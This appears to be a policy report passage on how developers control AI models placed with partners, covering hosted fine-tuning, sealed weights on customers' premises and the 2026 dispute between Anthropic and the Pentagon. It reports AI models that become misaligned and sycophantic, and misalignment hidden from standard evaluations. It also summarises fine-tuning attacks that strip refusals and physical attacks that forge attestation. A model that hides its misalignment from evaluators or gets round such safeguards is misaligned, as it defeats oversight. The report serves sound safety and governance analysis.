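In a hosted service, the customer uploads a file of examples. The developer trains the model on its own computers and gives the customer an address where they can use it, but doesn't give them the weights. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service in 2023, the only training setting they could choose was the number of passes through the data. The developer can read the examples and test the finished model before the customer can use it.

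A partner with the weights chooses the data, the method and the length of training, and the developer sees none of it. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that defences which constrain training while it runs, or repair the model afterwards, assume somebody controls fine-tuning centrally. A developer that hands over weights can therefore rely only on whatever resistance it built into them beforehand.

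### What ten examples could do

Qi and colleagues carried out the ten-example, 20-cent experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo and also tested Meta's Llama 2, whose weights they could download. They wrote 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The developers had used thousands or millions of data points to teach these models to behave safely. Fine-tuning on 100 or fewer harmful examples removed most of the effect of that safety training in both models, which then also complied with harmful requests unlike any in those examples.

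Fine-tuning on popular collections of harmless instructions and answers also made both models comply with more of the harmful requests, though the effect was smaller. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may erase part of a model's safety training, or that training a model to be more helpful makes it less likely to refuse. A school that fine-tuned a model as a tutor could therefore make it less safe without noticing.

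These results count partly against the idea that access predicts what partners can do. OpenAI had the weights and the machines, and it ran the training itself, yet a customer could still remove restraints that OpenAI wanted to keep. OpenAI could have blocked the change only if it had recognised the data as dangerous. Filters can miss such data because they usually check examples one at a time, while the effect on the model depends on the whole set. A customer can therefore change a hosted model as far as the developer's checks allow in practice, which may be further than the developer intends.

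### Changes that nobody ordered

Early in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger side effect. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws the user had not asked for. The resulting model wrote bad code, but it also sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice when asked about unrelated subjects (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley's group called this emergent misalignment.

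In a control experiment, the same flawed code appeared as material for a security course, and the broad effect largely disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The effect evidently depended on whether the examples showed an assistant secretly harming its user, not on the code itself.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions per field, with correct and incorrect answers. Training GPT-4o on incorrect answers from any one field made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions such as robbing a bank.

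They then compared the model's internal activity before and after the fine-tuning and found patterns associated with unpleasant characters. They named one of these patterns the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned versions made them behave better. They propose that a model learns many characters from the text it first trains on, and that bad examples from one narrow area shift it towards the unpleasant ones.

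It is uncertain how often this happens to customers by accident. Wang and colleagues saw it with natural human-written data only when fine-tuning had made the model slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the relevant patterns. Many were stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause the effect, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. A bank that trains a model on its own letters probably faces little risk, but the risk is greater for a company that generates its training examples with another model and does not check them.

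The effect at first seemed easy to undo, because Wang and colleagues suppressed it completely on their tests by fine-tuning the model on about 200 harmless examples. Dubiński and colleagues found that such training can hide the problem instead of removing it. They used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of flawed code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when nine-tenths of the mixture was flawed code, misaligned answers to standard questions made up less than 0.4 per cent of the total for GPT-4o and 2.1 per cent for GPT-4.1. When the researchers asked for answers formatted like code, the rates rose to 25 and 43 per cent respectively. Some of this hidden misalignment remained after further training on as many as 10,000 harmless examples.

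A developer that tests a customer's model with standard questions could therefore approve one that misbehaves in the customer's own setting. Controlling the training itself may be a better defence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a method that blocks the relevant internal patterns throughout fine-tuning, which cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. A developer that hosts the model could make this method standard, but a partner that has the weights would have to choose to use it.

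Emergent misalignment also complicates positive control. A customer who trains a model on sloppy code and gets one that recommends crimes has changed the model without directing the change. The power to change a model is less precise than the power to run it, and both the developer and the customer may misjudge the result.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to estimate how dangerous someone else could make the larger model (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch. To simulate the attacker's training, they used OpenAI's own training system, which was among the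 best in the industry.

OpenAI researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They compared it with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High", its threshold for serious risk, in both areas. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, and scored below o3 in cybersecurity.

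According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even this training had not brought the model to the High level. OpenAI also found that gpt-oss was at most slightly ahead of other open models in biology, and the true gap was probably smaller because OpenAI had not given the other models the same malicious training. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

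The experiment suggests that fine-tuning is much better at removing a model's restraint than at adding to its abilities. If so, the danger from a partner with the weights depends mostly on what the original model could already do. The result is therefore reassuring only about gpt-oss and models of similar ability. A leading model from late 2026 would start out much more capable, and the same training would presumably remove its refusals too.

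OpenAI had to run these tests before the release because it could not take the model back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts gpt-oss with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the updated GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

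### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make a model's refusals harder to train away. They often report that their methods withstand thousands of training steps or more, but when other researchers attack the methods, the best last only several hundred steps, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reported that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse the methods' effects.

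In the broadest comparison, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models with up to eight billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 configurations for each pair of model and attack. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model reached at least 0.74 under the most effective attack against it. Preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

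Five of the 21 models already had published defences. TAR, the most resistant, lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the general test from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. The researchers then added seven defences to three ordinary models, and none withstood the full set of attacks without damaging the model.

Some defences did better against a weaker attack of at most 64 training steps, with harmful examples making up 2 per cent of the data. One of them, Booster, cut the harmfulness score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, though it helped much less on a Llama model. A customer of a hosted service may be limited to roughly this kind of attack if the developer screens the data and limits the training. The same defence could therefore be useful while the model stays on the developer's servers but nearly worthless once a partner has the weights.

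In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text), and for some of them first removed documents related to biological threats. The stricter of their two filters discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones, which removed about 8 per cent of the main collection. The other filter used a second program on part of the data to recover harmless documents that the list had caught. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

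The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but poorly on questions about biological threats. They still did poorly after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filters had removed. By this measure, filtering was more than ten times as durable as the earlier methods.

The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. At that pace, the several hundred steps that defeat other safeguards would take around an hour. A lock that delays the use of a warhead by an hour might be enough if the owner's troops are nearby. The same delay makes little difference for a model on a partner's own computers, because the developer will not know about the attack and could not interrupt it. This fits the nuclear record, in which locks were weakest against a holder with plenty of time.

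A model trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information included in the prompt. A second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of a subject, helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both trained the model further and supplied the information in the prompt. The models were small by current standards, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger ones would need more thorough filtering.

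Filtering worked less well for OpenAI. It removed hazardous biology from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount taken from several other biology collections, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as they would have expected without the cuts. Casper and colleagues conclude from the mixed evidence that filtering can work for whole fields of science, depending on how developers do it. It does not work well for attitudes, such as a willingness to refuse, and they are unsure whether it works for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

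One of these limits could be useful to a developer that hosts its model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer could run a filtered model for everyone and connect it to a database of the missing knowledge only for customers it trusts. The database would be available to a vaccine laboratory but not to an anonymous subscriber, much as a headquarters with separate codes can release some weapons and keep others locked.

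### What OpenAI's customers may fine-tune now

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages, ending in January 2027. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it excluded organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. OpenAI did not give a reason in the notice.

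OpenAI never offered its newest models for fine-tuning. In April, a reply in *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), on OpenAI's developer forum, confirmed that customers could not fine-tune the GPT-5 family. In May, a customer complained in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that the choice had shrunk to versions of GPT-4.1 for ordinary fine-tuning and o4-mini for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of training it to copy them. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini for retirement in October. Customers who still have access are therefore fine-tuning models well behind the company's best.

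Hosted services typically run training data through moderation filters. OpenAI also appears to check whether a finished model still refuses harmful requests, judging by customers' complaints in May 2026 that errors in this check were holding up their jobs. The company therefore controls who may fine-tune, which models they may change, what data they may use and whether they receive the finished model.

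Closing the service shows how complete this control is, since OpenAI only had to publish a timetable to end its customers' power to change its hosted models. Some customers may switch to gpt-oss or another open model. OpenAI would then no longer see their data or the models they made, so the closure could leave it knowing less about how people alter its models.

### The EU's rule on modifiers

If a company modifies a model and the new version causes harm, somebody has to decide who was responsible for assessing the risk. The European Union's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally its developer, to document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against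 theft. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a change meets this test if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

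The Commission measures computing power in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations. Modifiers who do not know the original model's figure and cannot estimate it use a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it does not.

A modifier who crosses the threshold must document only the changes and the new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the additional duties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach their obligations.

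A footnote in the guidelines also addresses hosted fine-tuning. Whether the original provider or the customer counts as the modifier depends on the case, and control of the weights may be an important factor. A provider that trains the model on its own machines might therefore count as the modifier, even though the customer chose the data. This is close to assigning responsibility by operational control, but it gives more weight to holding the model than to deciding what the model should learn.

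The compute threshold is a poorer measure of control. Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text, so training runs on the same model can be compared by the amount of text they use. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models, they used 305 million tokens, about 0.06 per cent of the 550 billion in the original training. They would have needed about 183 billion, or 600 times as many, to reach the threshold of a third. The ten examples that undid the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo were even further below it. A company might therefore cross the threshold by teaching a model Finnish from an enormous collection of harmless text, but not by removing its refusals in an afternoon.

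In the Commission's defence, a low threshold would impose paperwork on every law firm that taught a model its drafting style. The rule of thumb is also only "indicative", and the underlying test mentions systemic risk, so a regulator could argue that a change to a powerful model is significant if it removes the safeguards, even if it takes little compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* makes this argument harder, because it says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they use more than a third of the original compute. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may reach the threshold at present and says it may revise its approach.

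Below the threshold, the AI Act treats the original developer as the model's only provider, though the partner who makes the change may still face liability under other laws or its contract. Above it, duties move to the modifier, which the Commission justifies by saying that the developer cannot reasonably foresee the effects of such large changes. This implies that developers should foresee the effects of smaller ones, which is a fair demand of a company that hosts the fine-tuning and can inspect the data. A developer that has handed over its weights can meet that demand only by testing in advance what the worst modifications would do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

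### Changing a model without holding it

Nuclear sharing has no close match for hosted fine-tuning, which lets a customer change a model on another continent by uploading a file. An allied squadron in 1960 might have been able to drop an American bomb, but it could not redesign the bomb from a distance. Ukraine's engineers would have needed access to the missiles to retarget them. In both cases, a government could prevent changes by keeping other people away from the weapon.

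This gives the customer less than a partner with the weights has. The developer can keep its filters around the altered model, monitor how the customer uses it and withdraw it. But custody of the weights does not ensure that a model stays as the developer made it. An inspector in 2023 could have confirmed that GPT-3.5 Turbo had never left the machines OpenAI used, but this would not have shown how easily a customer could remove its refusals. The inspector would have had to examine how OpenAI screened the fine-tuning data and tested the results to find that out.

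## Technical locks for weights on a partner's premises, 2024 to 2026

Some customers want to run a model on their own premises. A bank may be barred from sending its clients' records to an outside server, and a defence ministry may keep its networks off the internet. A developer that gives such a customer unencrypted weights can rely only on a contract to protect them. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips involved, says the biggest risk for developers is that the owner of the machines will steal the weights. Sealed weights are meant to prevent this by staying encrypted until a key arrives, which is sent only under conditions the developer sets.

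### How the key reaches the model

Running a model requires calculating with its weights. Doing this while the weights stay encrypted was not yet practical for large models in 2025, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The weights must therefore be decrypted somewhere on the customer's premises. Confidential computing confines the decrypted weights to a protected part of the machine called a trusted execution environment.

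The paper and NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a guide for companies that install such systems, describe much the same procedure:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the customer the encrypted file. Anyone can copy the file, but nobody can run it without the key.
2. The customer's computer starts a protected environment with a program for loading models. The program contains no secrets.
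3. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software, a number that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs it. This is called attestation.
4. The environment sends the signed evidence to a key server. The evidence includes a random number that the server has just issued, so nobody can pass off an old record as a new one.
5. The server compares the evidence with a list of approved software and hardware. It withholds the key if, for example, the firmware is unfamiliar or someone has switched off a security feature.
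6. If everything matches, the server encrypts the key so that only this environment can read it, and sends it. The environment decrypts the weights in its protected memory and begins to answer prompts.

The loading program handles both the readable weights and the customer's prompts, so the security of both depends on it. A program built by the customer might copy the weights to a disk, and one built by the developer might send the prompts back to the developer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that all parties inspect the source code, compile it separately, and check that the results are identical. Attestation proves only that an approved program is running, so it would not detect a flaw in that program.

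### Who can refuse the key

The developer and the customer can each prevent a sealed model from starting. In NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, the developer sets the policy for releasing the key and the customer controls the machines. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* notes that whoever operates the machines can still turn off the power, block the network or refuse to start the system. The arrangement resembles the two keys at a Thor missile site, but officers there had to turn their keys for each launch, while the developer's key lets the model answer every prompt until the machine restarts.

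The developer's veto also depends on where the key server is. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for it:

| Location of the key server | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company's key service, in the developer's account | Easiest to set up | The cloud company, or a thief who takes over the account, could change the rules and decrypt the weights |
| A machine that belongs to the developer | The cloud company cannot change the rules | The developer must build it securely and connect it to an outside network |
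| Inside the protected environment | The key never leaves the protected hardware | Hard to build, especially if the environment cannot store anything permanently |

For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key server disconnected and connecting it only when an approved system needs to decrypt the weights. They also warn developers to withdraw approval from old versions of the loading program, because an attacker could otherwise run a version with a known flaw, pass attestation and receive the key.

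An air-gapped site cannot reach a key server in the developer's offices. NVIDIA's design allows for this by letting the customer manage the key service and store in advance the data needed to check the chips. The developer can still decide beforehand which software may receive the key, but it cannot later send an instruction to cut the customer off. It could write an expiry date into the original policy if the system had a clock that the customer could not turn back.

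### Gemini on customers' machines

In 2025 Google's Gemini became the first leading proprietary model offered for use on customers' own premises, according to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*. Anthropic and OpenAI did not support this for their latest models at the time. Google supplies the hardware for the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, while customers use their own for the connected version, according to Sambi's *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (2026).

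In the connected form that Google Cloud documents, the customer buys a Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips, in an exact configuration that Google has certified, and gives Google the server's identification numbers. A Google technician then visits to install the software. The server needs a constant internet connection, over which Google keeps checking the attestation. If this "heartbeat" stops for more than 30 minutes, the protected environments shut down until it returns.

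The heartbeat gives Google a continuing veto that key release alone would not. Google could presumably stop a customer's model within about half an hour by ending the checks, though its documentation presents them as a way to verify the software, not as a threat to customers. The heartbeat also makes the system less reliable for the customer. A builder who cuts the wrong cable outside a bank could shut down the bank's model, much as General Lemnitzer feared that a lost connection could leave American troops with weapons they could not fire.

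Google's documents contain much less about control over what customers ask. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes the aim as protecting weights and prompt data during use. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, customers keep all their data on their own premises. The seal therefore also keeps prompts hidden from Google, although Google can check the software.

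The best public account of the air-gapped form comes from Cirrascale Cloud Services, which sells it. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, said in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the model is held only in memory that empties when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the protections, he said, the machine shuts down and records the violation, and the customer has to send it back. To get a new version of Gemini, the customer must connect the machine to Google briefly over a private link or accept a replacement server.

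An air-gapped system cannot exchange heartbeat signals with Google, so Google's practical leverage over a customer running one is probably to withhold the next version. That might not matter to a customer satisfied with the version it has. Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security agencies, likewise ran on Pentagon networks without a remote off switch.

Driggers's tamper response sounds like the disabling feature on some nuclear weapons, but it can work only if the machine detects the tampering. VentureBeat goes further and writes that even physical possession of the machine doesn't give anyone access to the model. But NVIDIA, whose chips the machine uses, lists physical attack among the threats its confidential computing does not protect against. The *Security Model* of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, likewise lists attacks by people with deep physical access to the hardware as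 a remaining risk for the company's own protected service.

### Chips that would need a licence

Researchers have proposed building the developer's or a government's veto into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes offline licensing, in which a chip needs a code that unlocks a set amount of computing. When the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or slows until its operator gets another code. Unlike Google's heartbeat, this needs no constant connection, so somebody could carry a new code to an air-gapped site every month.

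Such a licence limits how much computation a customer can run, whatever the purpose. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion operations to produce each token, so a licence for 10²⁰ operations would allow about 500 million tokens. The customer could use them to write business letters or malware.

A more ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees or FlexHEG, would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that supervises the chip and could enforce different rules as needs changed. The owner of the machine controls what information reaches this device and could block a command to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore concludes that refusing to renew a licence is the only reliable remote off switch. Google's system stops when a signal is missing for the same reason.

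FlexHEG could also restrict a chip to running approved models with particular safeguards switched on, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). This would come closer than any existing seal to controlling how a customer uses a model. But people could still run stolen weights on chips without the mechanism, including the millions already sold.

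The FlexHEG modules were not close to being a product in mid-2025. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) called them "conceptual", and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) said that work on them was at an early stage, with the details of how to build them still undecided. Confidential computing is much further along. NVIDIA supports it on three generations of chips, the newest being Rubin (*Confidential AI Solutions*), and has published the first generally available version of a standard design for running models this way (*Release Notes*). A developer that wants an expiring licence in 2026 therefore has to build one from attestation and key release.

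### Grades of attacker

Whether a seal is good enough depends on who is trying to break it. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out a scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND. They identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights and defined five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger attacker:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional criminals looking for easy targets
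- SL3: crime syndicates and insiders
- SL4: ordinary operations by the leading state hacking organisations
- SL5: the same organisations when the theft is a top priority

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the RAND report strongly recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5, with three further conditions. The protected environment must resist physical attack, generate and store the encryption key itself, and run only audited and signed code. The second condition effectively puts the key server inside the protected environment. On a customer's premises, this could conflict with the developer's wish to keep a veto, because a key server there can follow old instructions indefinitely if new ones cannot reach it.

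The condition about physical attack is harder to meet. In 2025 several research groups showed that physical access to a server can defeat some of the protections in Intel's and AMD's processors, which NVIDIA's system relies on. One team, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, extracted protected data with a device that cost less than 50 euros. Another, mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, obtained the secret keys that sign attestation evidence, and showed that this also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's chips, as SecurityWeek reported. Someone who can forge the evidence can make an unprotected machine look approved, and the key server will send it the key without the attacker having to break into a protected environment.

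The chip makers did not dispute the findings. In *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice about the second attack, Intel said its product was not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD took the same position, and neither company planned a fix, according to SC Media. This position is defensible for a large cloud data centre, where guards and cameras keep most people away from the servers. It is much less reassuring to a developer whose model is on a customer's premises, because the customer controls who can reach the servers.

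Sources also disagree about whether NVIDIA's Blackwell chips encrypt their memory. *CloakLM* says that weights sit unencrypted in the memory of both Hopper and Blackwell chips, behind controls on which software may read them, because decrypting them at every step would slow the model too much. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) agrees about Hopper's H100 but says that Blackwell adds memory encryption. An ordinary administrator cannot read the weights in either case, but memory encryption would matter against an attacker with a laboratory.

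For now, the strongest protection may require a purpose-built facility. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes facilities for running models at Security Level 5 (SL5), with limited connections and fixed software. They would probably suit a government better than a bank that wants a single server in its own offices.

### Wiesner's objectives applied to weights

In 1962 Jerome Wiesner told Kennedy to decide what a lock on nuclear weapons was for, and listed four possible objectives. These also apply well to AI models, though a seal on weights does not achieve them in the same order.

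The equivalent of **a single deranged person** is one rogue or careless employee of the partner. A seal should usually prevent that employee from copying the weights, since even an administrator can neither find a readable file on the disk nor inspect the protected memory. It would probably have prevented the Mistral leak. But an employee with a normal account can still ask the model for help with a crime, and only the partner's controls on its staff or filters around the model would hinder that.

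A seal may be most useful for meeting legal and political requirements. A developer can show a regulator or a court that it never gave the customer readable weights, and the key server's log records each release of the key. NVIDIA calls attestation "the point where the business agreement becomes enforceable". This is true of the terms on copying the weights or changing the software, but not of a usage policy, because attestation does not check what users type.

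**Unauthorised use in a crisis.** In an emergency, the partner's own staff might decide to ignore the contract, perhaps with their leaders' approval. A developer could stop them by withholding the heartbeat signal if it knew what they were doing, but the seal that protects the weights also hides their prompts. It would have to learn of the breach from a whistle-blower or a newspaper. At an air-gapped site, it could do nothing even then until the licence expired, if there was one. The customers most likely to face an emergency, such as armed forces, also have the best reasons to refuse a heartbeat. Permissive action links (PALs) on nuclear weapons involved the same trade-off between control and availability, but a headquarters could settle it by deciding when to send the codes, whereas the developer and customer of a sealed model must settle it when they install the machine.

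An organised group that steals the server and turns it off has only encrypted weights. If the server needs a key from the developer to restart, a developer that knows about the theft can withhold it. This works well against burglars, but the protection in current chips looks weak against a state, which could keep the machine running where it stands, attack the hardware at leisure and forge attestation evidence. The customer's own government is the most worrying case, since it can take over the building legally and may have a laboratory equipped for such an attack.

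Sealed weights therefore fit the prediction from the nuclear record that a lock is better at stopping insiders than at stopping a determined holder with plenty of time, though public evidence supports this only partly. The physical attacks took place in laboratories, and there is no public case of a customer trying to extract a sealed leading model.

### One extraction is enough

A thief who defeats the PAL on one bomb leaves the others locked, and the owner will notice that the bomb is missing. If someone extracts the weights of a sealed model, however, every copy they make is unlocked. The customer's sealed server may go on working normally, and its heartbeat would not necessarily reveal the extraction.

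This changes how risk grows with the number of customers. Suppose 50 customers have the same sealed model, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing the weights. The chance of at least one loss in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent, and over three years it is about 78 per cent. With 50 bombs and the same odds, the owner would expect to lose one every two years, which would be terrible, but the locks on the remaining bombs would still be useful. After one customer loses the weights, the seals on all the other copies are nearly pointless as a defence against copying.

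Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies of a model with the same key. Separate keys limit the damage if a thief steals one, but every copy contains the same weights. They also warn that a thief might store encrypted weights for years in the hope of eventually decrypting them. A developer can reduce its losses by sealing only older models. Google's guide to the connected form lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, which dates from 2025, though Driggers says that Cirrascale's air-gapped customers get "full blown Gemini".

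### Sealing the filters in

The other large difference from a bomb is that a model can be put to a new use with every prompt. A headquarters can unlock one weapon for one mission, but once the key to a model's weights is released, the customer can run the model on any input. NVIDIA states that the customer controls the inputs, where the outputs go and what is kept in the logs.

A seal preserves the model's trained refusals as long as the approved software offers no way to fine-tune the model. To preserve the safety stack too, the developer could put its filters inside the protected environment and include them in the fingerprint. If the customer removed a filter, the fingerprint would change and the server would withhold the key. The key-release procedure allows this arrangement, which would give the developer some control over use without letting it read the prompts.

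A filter sealed in with the model would still be weaker than one on the developer's own servers. A developer that hosts the model can spot a customer who rewords a forbidden question 500 times, close the account and improve the filter the same day. At an air-gapped site, the customer can keep trying against the same filter for months without the developer seeing the attempts. A sealed model could lock itself after too many refusals, as later PALs do after a few wrong codes, but a hospital would not buy a model that shut down because it had refused too many of its doctors' legitimate questions about poisons.

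It is also unclear whether developers want to impose filters on these customers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google's 2025 release for its Distributed Cloud included safety tools that let companies detect harmful content and enforce policies. That wording suggests that customers would use the tools on their own staff. If the customer can switch them off, a sealed model is no more restricted in its use than a plain one, except by the refusals in its weights.

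## Claude on Pentagon networks and the court rulings of 2026

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a group of models that Anthropic made for national security customers. Anthropic supplied each model to the Pentagon or a main contractor but did not run it, and military users reached it through the platforms of Anthropic's business partners. Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic came into dispute over how Claude could be used, and their lawsuits put on record details that companies and armed forces normally keep private.

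The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. Most of the technical facts came from evidence that Anthropic had submitted. Pentagon officials offered no evidence against these facts, although they had a strong motive to contradict Anthropic and were well placed to do so because the models were on the Pentagon's systems.

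### Who had which power

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude through the model's training, a safety stack and a usage policy. Claude Gov had a much thinner safety stack. A monitoring program recorded a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the program could not block anything or affect the model's answers.

The usage policy for the Pentagon was also looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

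| Power | The Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Could run the model on any prompt | Had no access to an installed model |
| Change | Decided whether to accept a new version | Could train a new version but not alter an installed one |
| Observe | Kept the prompts and risk scores on their side | Saw neither |
| Stop | Could switch the model off | Could not switch it off |

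Of the five forms of licensed access, hosting by a cloud partner is the closest match to Claude on Pentagon networks. But Anthropic had less control over Claude Gov than over its models on Amazon Bedrock, where in June 2026 it could ask AWS to cut off customers. To cut off the Pentagon, it would have had to ask the Pentagon itself or a company working for it.

Anthropic couldn't patch an installed model the way a software company patches a program. To correct one, it had to train a new model that replaced the old one completely. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then tested the new model with prompts that imitated real tasks before they approved it, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised those tests. The installed model stayed unchanged until the Pentagon accepted a replacement.

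This arrangement does not seem to have worried the Pentagon at first. While both limits were in force, its security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for Top Secret work, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

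Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to select and kill people without supervision, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address". A promise to obey the law would not have met his concern, because the surveillance he worried about might be legal.

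Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered in January 2026 that every Pentagon AI contract contain an "any lawful use" clause. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that they would never have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of military contracts. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to fill orders for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it.

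Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others that relied on it six months to do so. He threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, but said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

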